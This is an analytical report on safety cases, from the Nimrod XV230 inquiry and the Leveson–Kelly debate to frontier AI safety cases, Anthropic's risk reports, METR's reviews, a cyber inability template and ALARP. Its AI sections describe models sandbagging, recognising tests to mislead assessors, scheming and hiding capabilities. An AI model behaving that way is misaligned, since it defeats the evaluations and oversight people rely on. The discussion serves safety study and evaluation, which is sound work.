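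Official recognition of good practice also takes time. A regulator can accept a method as good practice only after somebody has tried it, and the software part of IEC 61508 went at least 16 years without a new edition. This delay cannot be the main explanation for C, because coding rules and stricter languages had been available for many years by the time Thomas asked his question.

A shortage of published examples probably matters more. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) explains that researchers have written reusable patterns for safety arguments, including patterns based on ALARP. It found few reports of their reuse, mainly because so few people publish their experiences. Courts also supply few examples. *A Fire Code for Software?* (Thomas, 2018) says that most of those whom HSE prosecutes plead guilty, so judges rarely examine a defence based on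 what was reasonably practicable.

Justification also costs money and may leave the product unchanged. *Cost of highly safety critical software* (2018) reproduces aviation figures of 3 to 12 lines of code a day at Level A and 8 to 20 at Level B. At those rates, a 6,000-line program would take 500 to 2,000 days of work at Level A and 300 to 750 at Level B. Much of the extra time probably goes to additional tests and independent checks, although Level A programs may also be harder to write.

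The cost gives managers a reason to postpone the work, but the figures do not show that they do. Writing a safety case can also improve a plant. A 2003 literature review for HSE by the consultancy Vectra found good support for the view that the offshore regulations had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations in such a structured way. Others questioned whether the benefits justified the cost.

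People also often write the safety case late. In a 2008 article, Kelly called one result the "apologetic safety case", an idea that the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* summarises. If a thorough analysis of a finished design reveals a serious problem, the company has to redesign the system, restrict its use or find an excuse. The resin company might discover the faulty filter a week before opening. It might then write that the program misses sudden jumps in temperature, but that this is acceptable because an operator will notice them.

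Projects can avoid writing the safety case late. A contributor to the mailing list describes a three-year rail project with 50 staff that recorded its hazards from the beginning, acted on each one and kept the evidence. The contributor checked the full list of hazards at the end, and the safety case was then a convenient way to explain the work to the rail authority.

The clearest documented example of any of these explanations is a safety case written late, by people outside the design and operating teams, for a military aircraft that had already been flying for more than 30 years.

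### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, serial number XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led an independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Haddon-Cave (2017) described the accident as a purely technical failure in which fuel leaked onto hot pipes.

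The inquiry concluded that a fuel tank had most likely overflowed while the aircraft was refuelling in the air. Fuel escaped through a valve, ran back along the fuselage and entered a bay containing a very hot air duct. The designers had created this danger in three stages, fitting the duct in about 1969, extending the hot-air system in about 1979 and adding permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989.

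Military regulations introduced in 2002 required a safety case that would identify such hazards. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. The technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*.

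The Military Aviation Authority, the regulator established after the accident, compares several statements in the safety case with the real aircraft:

| Statement in the safety case | What was true |
|---|---|
| Equipment in the bay would detect and suppress a fire | The bay had neither kind of equipment |
| Crews used the hot duct only when starting the engines | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
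| Insulation kept the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some parts |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had about 30 such leaks in 1988 |

Someone could have checked the first and third statements by looking inside an aircraft. A pilot could have corrected the second, and a mechanic the fourth. But the operators at the Nimrod's base did not know the safety case existed, and only one computer terminal, at a BAE site, gave full access to it.

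BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", as Haddon-Cave explains in his executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. These included H73, the fire hazard from the duct. At meetings in 2004, BAE gave its customer the misleading impression that it had finished the work properly. The ministry's team later classified H73 as tolerable, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

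Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as a form to fill in, and so assumed the conclusion they were supposed to test.

Thirty years of service could not support that conclusion. In a speech to the *Piper 25* conference, Haddon-Cave said that the refuelling equipment had changed the aircraft and that crews had flown it more intensively from the late 1990s. He also said that earlier fuel leaks had caused no alarm. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in preparation, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which he thought should have been taken as a warning.

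The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* reports that Haddon-Cave's review named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident and criticised a "culture of paper safety" at the expense of real safety. But he concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have found the fire risks and prevented the loss. He objected to how people had written and approved this one. He also blamed years of reorganisation and budget cuts, during which the ministry's logistics organisation was trying to reduce its costs by 20%.

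He recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "Risk Cases", bringing the work in-house and concentrating on the most serious hazards. The new name would help only if it changed the writer's task. An engineer who must show that the aircraft is safe can cite its 30 years in service without opening the bay, but would have a reason to open it if the task were to list the ways fuel could reach a hot duct.

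### Whether safety cases invite confirmation bias

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, criticised safety cases as prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to interpret doubtful evidence as support. She had studied safety cases after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people were recommending them for the American offshore industry.

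In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson (2014) objected that the writer of a safety case sets out to show that a system is safe, and that a reviewer who follows the writer's reasoning tends to share this bias. She added that a regulator needs experts who can evaluate any kind of argument a company submits. Norway had about 100 inspectors and auditors for 105 offshore installations, and Britain had roughly one inspector per installation, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations. Leveson therefore expected an American safety case system to lack adequate oversight. She also reported that some American companies supported safety cases because they hoped to escape strict procedures.

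Leveson prefers prescriptive rules based on experience. She argued that following a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because the company does not choose what to tell the regulator. This goes too far, since the resin company could obey a rule to test every decision in its program and still approve the faulty filter. A better rule would require a test of the fastest runaway that the chemistry allows, but somebody has to recognise that danger before they can write the rule.

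In the same discussion, Ladkin (2014) asked why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs do not suffer badly from it. Aviation's good record suggests that people can control the effects of bias, but it does not show that they would control them as well using safety cases as they do using aviation's objectives.

Kelly's 2008 article came three years before Leveson's paper, but it contains the main defence against her criticism. He described seven ways in which people misuse safety cases, and Haddon-Cave thought the article should be compulsory reading for many people who produce them. Besides writing the case too late, people may treat the document as the goal, copy the structure of an earlier case or stop using the case once it is finished. They may hide difficulties behind a neat claim, such as that all identified hazards have been dealt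 with, or be too impressed by a colourful diagram. The regulator may also lack the skill to challenge the argument. Kelly's remedy is to start early, analyse the particular system in depth, keep using the case and give it to reviewers able to criticise it.

Nimrod fits Kelly's description well, but it also fits Leveson's. Kelly's advice may be enough if only a few companies misuse safety cases, but if most do, a regulator should judge the method by how people normally use it. Andrew Rae, then at the University of York, replied to Leveson that he saw no reason why safety cases should be worse than prescription when people use them properly, but he was not convinced that any industry consistently used them that way, with the possible exception of rail. He compared them to a car that is very safe below 40 mph but that everyone drives at 50.

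Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, answers the charge of bias by noting that British and Australian offshore regulators challenge each case rigorously. He thinks Leveson gives too little attention to their role. He worked on the British regime for HSE, so he is defending a system he helped to build. His answer is still reasonable for countries with enough inspectors, but it does not address Leveson's point about countries without them. The independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case approved reports it had not read, so appointing a reviewer is not enough.

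Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that she gives no source and that published North Sea figures do not support her. But the figures he cites start in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case rules took effect, so they cannot show what the rules changed. He also questions her comparison with American nuclear submarines, which have an excellent record without safety cases. Detailed rules suit the submarines better because one organisation runs a few similar classes, whereas many companies run offshore installations that are nearly all different.

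### Studies of whether safety cases work

Much of the direct evidence is practitioners' opinion. Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, invited 45 people for interviews, and nine agreed. They were two software developers, two safety analysts, a research engineer, two assessors from an American federal agency and two university researchers. After the interviews, participants rated the importance of each benefit of assurance cases from 1 to 5.

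| Benefit | People who mentioned it | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer communication about safety | 7 | 3.86 |
| More rigorous thinking about safety | 3 | 3.86 |
| A way to assess new systems that have no rules yet | 2 | 3.71 |
| Diagrams that are easy to understand | 4 | 3.14 |

The averages fit seven responses but not eight or nine, so two of the nine people probably did not answer these questions. With seven responses, the difference between 3.86 and 3.71 equals a one-point change in one person's answer.

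Participants rated navigating very large safety cases as the most important problem, followed by keeping the case up to date as the software changes. Some also worried that a manufacturer could leave out an inconvenient aspect of safety. Seven of the nine recommended starting the case early and updating it often. Cheng and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and safety events, so people with an interest in safety cases were probably more likely to take part. The interviews help identify problems, but they do not measure how common they are or whether safety cases prevent accidents.

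The Vectra review covered opinions about the benefits and disadvantages of the British offshore regime. A larger 2017 NASA study by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill also relied on published work and interviewees' self-reports. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins examined this literature and concluded that the evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. Their criticism is more persuasive because all three work at York, where much of the method originated. They add that researchers have not established whether most other safety activities are valuable either.

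Serious accidents are too rare to show quickly whether safety cases reduce risk. Suppose 100 plants use safety cases and 100 similar plants do not. Each plant without a safety case has a serious accident once in 1,000 years on average, and safety cases halve the risk. Over ten years, researchers would expect one accident in the group without safety cases and half an accident in the other. The two groups could easily have the same number by chance. Companies also keep their safety cases confidential, and few would pay to develop the same system twice for an experiment.

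Habli, Alexander and Hawkins therefore recommend studying how a safety case is supposed to work as well as whether accidents fall. They outline a comparison of three ways to justify aircraft software: a safety case with an explicit argument, a detailed list of hazards, and the documents that DO-178C requires. Researchers would first compare how well the engineers understood and controlled dangerous failures, then count safety incidents caused by software over five years. One hypothesis is that a more rigorous argument would make little difference for conventional wheel brakes but would reduce incidents for an aircraft that taxis by itself. They expect the full study to be expensive and think case studies inside companies are more practical.

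*What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examines safety cases in healthcare through a case study at several sites. Such a study can show in detail how staff find and manage hazards, but without a comparison group it cannot show how many accidents a safety case prevents.

Reviewing is easier to test because the experiment would not need an accident. Rae suggested studying which errors reviewers miss, whether an explicit argument helps them find weaknesses, and whether telling them that a system is probably safe makes them less critical. Researchers could hide known faults, such as the resin plant's filter, in several sets of documents. They could give half the reviewers a safety case and the other half the same evidence without the argument, then count the faults each group found. This would test Leveson's and Kelly's claims more directly than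 another survey of opinions.

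## Safety cases proposed for advanced AI

In 2024, researchers began to work out how a developer of frontier AI could write a safety case for a model before releasing it. This is harder for a model such as Anthropic's Claude than for the resin plant's shutdown program, because the model's behaviour develops during training on huge amounts of text and feedback rather than being written line by line, and people use it for almost anything.

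### From engineering to AI

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, borrowed the idea from British industry. They were concerned with catastrophes, such as billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths, and they distinguished four kinds of argument that a model will not cause one:

- Inability: the model could not do it even without safeguards.
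- Control: the model could not do it with the existing safeguards in place.
- Trustworthiness: the model could do it but consistently behaves well.
- Deference: AI advisers judge that the model is safe, and they are at least as credible as human decision-makers.

Later that year, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketched an early safety case based on a model's inability to cause harm. The case listed dangerous capabilities as red lines and cited evidence that the model had not crossed them. The paper did not claim that such a case would be sufficient or sound, even for the models of the time.

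The British government's AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, also started a research programme on safety cases in 2024. In *Safety cases at AISI*, it took its definition of a safety case from the military's Defence Standard 00-56. It thought nobody could yet write a full case for models much more advanced than those of 2024, because every method of measuring or limiting their risks depended on unsolved research problems. It therefore planned "sketches", each based on guesses about the details of one safety method, so that other people could look for flaws. AISI considered capability tests sufficient for the models of 2024, which could not cause the most severe harms, but expected stronger models to need other arguments.

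### What developers publish

Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety frameworks. These frameworks have also sorted models into levels by capability, which Feakins and colleagues compare to safety integrity levels (SILs). The comparison is loose, because a SIL sets a target failure rate, whereas the AI levels describe capabilities that call for stronger safeguards.

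In October 2025, Anthropic published a trial risk assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that the risk of its models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering threats, evidence and safeguards. It also aims to "work towards a practice of" comprehensive outside review, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Mowshowitz regards the policy as a plan because Anthropic can change it at any time. An offshore operator, by contrast, commits an offence if it departs from its accepted safety case.

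Although Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is not called a safety case, its section on misalignment has the structure of one. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic makes eight main claims, and divides several into sub-claims. For example, it gives four reasons to doubt that its models have a severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally and that nobody has noticed:

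| Source of evidence | How likely Anthropic considers the misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with its earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experience with adversarially designed training | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training processes it used for these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| Its assessment of these models' alignment | Unlikely |
| All four together | Very unlikely |

The conclusion is stronger than any of the four reasons could support alone, so it depends on the reasons not sharing a single cause of error. One possible shared cause is a model that recognises when it is being tested and then behaves better. Such a model could mislead its assessors, and similar models could have misled the assessors of earlier generations. Anthropic lists this awareness among the section's limitations and says it may be more common than the company believes.

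Experience with earlier models also resembles a "proven in use" claim for software. That experience is evidence that a new model is safe only if the new model resembles the old ones and someone would have noticed any serious misalignment in them. Each generation is more capable than the last, so Anthropic has to argue for both assumptions.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a personal blog's commentary on the report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It kept the rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated. A test can no longer show that a model lacks an ability once the model scores near the maximum.

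### The disputed speed of research

The threat from automated research is that AI could help build its successors faster than people can make them safe. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic said the factor might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

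In November, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

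"Not yet by a factor of 2" may have been accurate, but a reader could take it to mean 1.3 or 1.97. HSE would not find a conclusion compelling if it depended on an estimate falling just short of a limit and the uncertainty was much larger than the gap. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by publishing its central estimate with a range.

METR could spot the difference because Anthropic had given it unusual access. The company supplied internal data over about 11 weeks, and METR also interviewed staff. Other people cannot fully check METR's work because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged in response that the redactions made checking harder, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could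 help others go faster.

The terms have varied between reviews. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It made no redactions, but the reviewers worked only from the company's internal report. Wilkinson held that a working system needs a regulator that can both challenge a case and stop the operation. METR has no power to stop an operation, but it has shown that it can challenge a case. In May it had already found (METR, 2026) that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion.

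### An argument that a model cannot help with cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are not among the August report's core threat models, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out, but they are the subject of the most detailed early template. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote it in Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation for an imaginary model. Shortened, it looks like this:

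- The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
  - It poses none through known kinds of attack.
    - It cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
      - It scores below the apprentice's level on tests of those skills. Evidence: test results, with an independent review.
      - The tests and the pass mark reflect real attacks. Evidence: experiments with people, and expert opinion.
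      - The testers brought out the model's full ability. Evidence: records of their methods, and the results of further training.
    - Similar claims cover other attackers, methods and targets.
  - It poses none through new kinds of attack. Evidence: monitoring, a procedure for revising the case, and a plan for taking the model offline.

A technical non-expert might be a data analyst with $1,000 and several weeks to spend. An apprentice has one to three years of professional experience. The tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters, so a computer can mark the answer.

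Suppose a developer following the template uses a test with 50 exercises. Non-experts using only internet search solve 6 on average, and apprentices solve 20. The developer sets the limit at 15 to leave a margin. With an evaluator giving occasional hints, the model solves 9. This is below the limit, so the model performs worse than an apprentice on the test. The developer then infers that it also performs worse than an apprentice on real systems, and therefore cannot raise a non-expert to an apprentice's level.

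### From "our tests did not find it" to "the model cannot do it"

The template uses two side-claims to get from a score of 9 on one set of attempts to "cannot", which covers every attempt that anyone might make after the release. The first is that the tests and pass mark are adequate, and the second is that the testers brought out the model's full ability. If either is false, even an accurate score of 9 proves little.

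The simplest problem is that a model may fail every test by chance. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking into a certain system on each independent attempt. If testers make 100 attempts, all of them will fail 90% of the time. An attacker with $1,000 could make 5,000 attempts at 20 cents each, and would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. To support a claim that the model cannot break in, the developer therefore has to compare the number of test attempts with the number an attacker can afford.

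Attackers may also use the model more skilfully than the testers did. Goemans and colleagues recommend that testers try many prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, and train it further on examples of successful attacks, until extra effort barely raises the model's scores. This is close to Malekzadeh and Bate's rule for deciding when to stop testing a program's response time, and it has the same weakness, because scores can level off well below what the model could do when testers run out of ideas. A government with a private collection of software vulnerabilities might train the model on data that no tester has. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting cautious limits to allow for such gains, but nobody knows in advance how large the margin should be.

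A model might also deliberately do badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered the models of the time very unlikely to be capable of this. Further training offers some protection, because a model should find it hard to keep hiding an ability while being trained to use it. By August 2026, the limitations Anthropic listed for its misalignment assessment included the possibility that its models had stronger hidden capabilities than it believed.

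The template saves work by testing the easiest attacks. If the model cannot help with these, the developer concludes that it probably cannot help with harder ones. As with Hughes's pressure vessel, this works only if the challenges can be clearly ordered from easy to hard, which may not be true of attacks for a model. A model might also produce fragments of an attack that an expert could use but a beginner could not assemble.

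Feakins and colleagues object that no argument connects the claim about new kinds of attack to its evidence. The gap is substantive, because monitoring can reveal a new attack only after it has begun, and does not show that the model poses no such risk. Goemans and colleagues themselves warn that harm could spread faster than the developer can respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model.

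AISI had anticipated the general difficulty, pointing out that a search that finds no danger is trustworthy only if there are positive reasons to think it would have found any that existed, such as a capable team with a good incentive to find problems. A developer could check this by training a model to have a dangerous skill and hide it, then seeing whether testers who had not been told could find it. If they missed it in half of their trials, the developer would know that a clean result from them was weak evidence of safety.

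Progress in AI has also limited where the argument applies. A developer could hardly claim that a model like the one that flagged thousands of possible flaws in open-source software cannot help people find weaknesses. The developer would instead have to argue that its safeguards prevent misuse, or restrict who can use the model.

### Judging the design as well as the finished model

Feakins and colleagues make a broader criticism of AI safety cases. They say that the cases justify release by testing a finished model, whereas engineers also rely on decisions they made while designing the system. Their argument has five steps:

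1. Researchers recommend safety cases for AI because other industries have used them successfully.
2. That recommendation makes sense only if AI safety cases adopt the methods that made the others work.
3. In other industries, a safety case draws on decisions from the whole life of the system, including which hazards the designers removed and how they guarded against the rest.
4. AI safety cases mostly argue that a model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong with it.
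5. The success of safety cases elsewhere therefore gives little reason to trust the AI versions.

They compare a model with an aircraft. An aircraft is safe because engineers made decisions throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm. Manufacturers also test it, for instance against bird strikes, but surviving the tests is only part of the argument that it is safe.

The first step fairly describes how Clymer, Buhl and their colleagues introduced the idea, but the success itself is uncertain. Habli, who co-wrote this criticism, judged with two colleagues in 2021 that the evidence for the value of safety cases was weak. Developers may also have other reasons to write safety cases. Goemans and colleagues hope that an explicit argument will reveal exactly where people disagree, which could happen even if no other industry had used safety cases.

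Feakins and colleagues state the second step in an extreme form, as a problem that arises if no relevant techniques carry over. But AI researchers have already borrowed claim trees, notation and the practice of listing objections. A more modest version is still persuasive, namely that they have borrowed the way engineers present an argument but too little of the hazard analysis that supplies its content.

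The third step is accurate, but tests of the finished product still matter. British nuclear inspectors want both good production and independent checks of the finished software, so a case based on tests alone would meet only one of their two requirements.

The fourth step fits the cyber template, which was written for decisions about release, the same decisions Clymer and colleagues focused on. The fourth step fits Anthropic's August report less well, because one of the report's sub-claims concerns the processes that produced the models, and the report also covers unreleased models and a review before staff start using a model. The criticism is therefore stronger against the research papers of 2024 and 2025 than against that section of the report.

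Some useful decisions have to be made early because they are hard to change just before release. For example, a developer can remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, or reject a design that performs better but hides the model's reasoning from human readers. Feakins and colleagues give an example of a safety case that covers two hazards: a model that helps with such weapons, and a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims. For each hazard, the case sets out what the developer did during development, at release and afterwards.

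### Whether training counts as design

A developer could reply that the comparison with aircraft fails because training does not let anyone specify a model's behaviour. An engineer can calculate the pressure that a thicker pipe will withstand. A developer who adds 10,000 examples of polite refusals knows that the model will probably refuse more often, but has to test it to learn how much more often and in which situations. On this view, evidence about training is only a prediction of what tests will show.

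Feakins and colleagues' own example gives this reply some support. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a training method reduced scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own aims, from more than 10% to less than 1%. Both figures come from tests, and the true reduction could be smaller if the models had learned to recognise those tests.

The reply shows that a design argument for a model will be weaker than one for a pipe, but design evidence can still be useful. Removing weapons data makes some dangerous knowledge harder for the model to acquire, at least until models can work it out for themselves, although it does not specify the model's behaviour. Keeping the reasoning readable gives monitors something to check, although it does not make the model safe.

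Testing is also harder if nobody can specify a model's behaviour, because the tests sample behaviour that nobody can predict. Suppose that careful training leaves a 10% chance of a hidden dangerous tendency and careless training a 50% chance. Suppose also that good tests catch 80% of dangerous models, but only 10% if the models can recognise the tests, and that the tests never reject a safe model.

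| Training | Chance of danger before testing | After passing good tests | After passing tests the model recognises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10% | 2.2% | 9.1% |
| Careless | 50% | 17% | 47% |

The tests in the last column barely change the probabilities, so almost all the confidence has to come from the training. This supports Feakins and colleagues' recommendation, even though aircraft are a poor analogy. But nobody has a record that would supply the 10% or the 50%. To start building one, developers could train many small models by the same process and count how many turn out badly, though large models might behave differently.

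Feakins and colleagues also criticise proposals to split the work into separate parts, such as a safety case for the first stage of training alone, because they say decisions at different stages interact. A developer might accept some dangerous knowledge in the first stage because later training will teach the model to refuse, while the team responsible for the later stage assumes the knowledge is not there. The resin plant's filter arose from the same kind of division of work between two firms.

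### The BIG argument

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) propose a wider kind of safety case that is balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG). A balanced case considers safety together with other ethical issues, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case connects the social, ethical and technical parts of the argument so that reviewers can trace each claim and see who is responsible. A grounded case follows established safety practice, including paying attention to context and matching effort to risk. The approach is meant to cover everything from a narrow image classifier to a system built on a frontier model.

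Suppose the resin company wants a chatbot to advise operators during an alarm. An inability argument would address whether the underlying model could help someone cause a catastrophe. A BIG argument would start with the plant and cover what happens if the advice is wrong, whether a tired operator would notice, and whether the shutdown system works without the chatbot. The company could answer many of these questions without understanding the model's inner workings.

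The BIG argument is most useful when the system has a definite job. A developer that releases a general-purpose model to millions of people cannot analyse every plant, hospital and office where they will use it. The developer could supply evidence about the model and leave each company to make the safety case for its own use, but no company's case would cover a criminal who uses the model at home. The narrower AI safety cases address that kind of misuse, so the BIG argument is better as a complement to them than as a replacement.

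### How much confidence to place in the conclusion

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template treats each claim as simply true or false, and suggest attaching probabilities. Suppose its conclusion depends on five claims, and a reviewer is 90% confident in each: the developer chose the right threats, the tests resemble real attacks, the pass mark is right, the results are accurate, and the testers brought out the model's full ability. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 59%. If they are not, it could be as low as 50%, when no two are ever wrong together, or as high as 90%, when they are always wrong together. To be 95% sure of the whole argument however the errors overlap, the reviewer would need to be 99% sure of each claim.

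The 59% is the chance that the argument is sound, not the chance that the model is safe, because the model may be safe even if the argument fails. A decision-maker who sees only the words "no unacceptable cyber risk" would learn neither figure.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on the cyber argument. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that makes the writer look systematically for reasons each claim might be false. They found it difficult to put meaningful numbers on their confidence, but trying to do so helped improve the safety case. The difficulty is useful, because an assessor who cannot decide between 60% and 95% confidence in a claim has probably found one that needs more evidence.

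Barrett and colleagues also proposed a way to make the estimates easier to reproduce. In the Delphi method, experts give separate estimates, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. Barrett and colleagues had language models play all the experts. Other people can easily repeat the procedure, but consistent answers are not necessarily correct. If the models all overlook the same thing, they may agree on a wrong figure, much as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs failed on the same inputs.

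The proposal to rank objections may be more practical. Developers will rarely have time to investigate every reason a case might fail, so they should start with the most important ones. For the cyber argument, that would probably mean spending less effort on checking the scores and more on finding out whether a better-equipped attacker could raise them.

### Whether writing the case distorts judgement

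Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, would prefer developers to publish risk reports instead of safety cases. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), he argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people's beliefs less accurate. An employee assigned to show that a model is safe has a reason to play down evidence that it is not, which is the confirmation bias that Leveson described. Greenblatt wants companies to concentrate on collecting evidence about risk.

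Feakins and colleagues reply that this objection applies to safety cases done badly. They argue that a good one gathers evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt is therefore repeating a warning safety engineers have long given about paperwork that merely confirms a decision. Their reply defends the method, but a developer with a release date and competitors is under the kind of pressure that leads to bad safety cases.

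Clymer and colleagues suggested instead that reviewers read a "risk case" alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence has rejected risk cases, which were also designed to replace safety cases. But the risk case that followed the Nimrod accident was the safety case under a new name, whereas Clymer and colleagues want a separate argument that the system is dangerous. A second team making that argument would have a reason to look for what the first had missed, provided the developer gave it the same access to the model and the data.

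Anthropic's August report is a partial test of Greenblatt's alternative. It is called a risk report, it lists its own limitations, and Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of such reports, welcomed the amount of new and sometimes alarming information in it. Yet METR, an outside group that had read the private version, found that the public version understated how fast research was accelerating. One example is not enough to tell whether a safety case would have been worse, but it shows that changing the type of document does not remove a company's incentive to describe its position favourably.

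## Applying the ALARP test to advanced AI

If a law required developers of frontier AI to reduce risk to as low as is reasonably practicable, a developer would have to work out who owes the duty and to whom, estimate the risk, estimate the cost of each further precaution, and compare its conduct with good practice. It could do some of this work in much the same way as a chemical company. The hardest parts would be estimating the risk and finding settled good practice.

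### Who owes the duty, and to whom

The company that trains a model is the natural duty holder, because it chooses the training data, the safeguards and the release date. Feakins and colleagues use the engineering term "risk owner" for whoever decides to accept the remaining risk. They think developers already implicitly act as risk owners when they publish safety documents.

Organisations that use the model also control part of the risk. HSE applies existing law to AI at work. It expects employers to assess any use of AI that affects health and safety, and to reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable. The resin company would owe this duty for a chatbot that advises its operators. Section 3 of the 1974 Act, which protects people outside the workforce, might also apply to a developer that trains models in Britain. No court appears to have decided whether Section 3 would cover harm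 done by a stranger using the model.

HSE counts only risks that duty holders can control, or whose consequences they can limit, through the way they run their business. A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can block a user or withdraw the model, but one that publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, cannot recall them. If a developer publishes the weights, its duty would therefore apply almost entirely to the decision to publish.

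HSE's method of assessing risk to hypothetical people works fairly well for advanced AI. The person might be a patient in intensive care when a cyberattack disables the hospital's computers, or anyone in an engineered pandemic. Few of these people agreed to the risk, so the stricter limit for the public would be the obvious starting point.

AI developers have no good equivalent of the ALARP test's quantity of risk. The resin company can multiply the rate of cooling failures by the failure rate of its shutdown system. An AI developer has no record of catastrophes caused by models, and can't do this calculation with a rating such as "very low".

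The sacrifice is easier to identify. It includes staff, computers and lost sales, but HSE excludes costs to anyone else, so a developer could not count the patients who wait longer for a drug its model might have helped find. That would remove a common argument against slowing down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lists AI's "great benefits" among his reasons for not stopping development, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The exclusion makes sense for a test of what a business owes to the people it endangers, but it makes ALARP a poor way to decide whether society should have the technology. Under Fingleton's proposed replacement, which takes into account whether a precaution would prevent a desirable activity, some of those benefits would count.

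### Near-unlimited severity

Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model had even a negligible chance of ending humanity, the severity "would appear to be infinite". They think ALARP eases this problem, because a risk owner can stop adding precautions once their cost is grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

The arithmetic doesn't support them if the severity really is infinite. A company may refuse a precaution only if

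C > D × Δp × L

where C is its cost, D is the disproportion factor, Δp is the reduction in the probability of catastrophe and L is the loss. If L is infinite, the right-hand side is infinite for any reduction, however small, and no cost is ever disproportionate. The company would have to take every precaution that helped at all, including abandoning the model. It also couldn't rank its options, because removing a 1 in 10 chance and removing a 1 in a billion chance would both be worth an infinite amount.

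ALARP therefore helps only after somebody has given the catastrophe a finite value. At HSE's current figure of £2,264,000 for preventing a death, the deaths of 8 billion people come to about £18,000 trillion. This leaves out future generations, and it stretches a figure meant for small changes in risk. Suppose a developer accepts it anyway and considers a precaution that costs £3 billion:

| Reduction in the chance of extinction | Benefit | Cost divided by benefit | Verdict at a factor of 10 |
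|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | £1.8 billion | 1.7 | Must adopt |
| 1 in 100 million | £181 million | 17 | May refuse |
| 1 in a billion | £18 million | 166 | May refuse |

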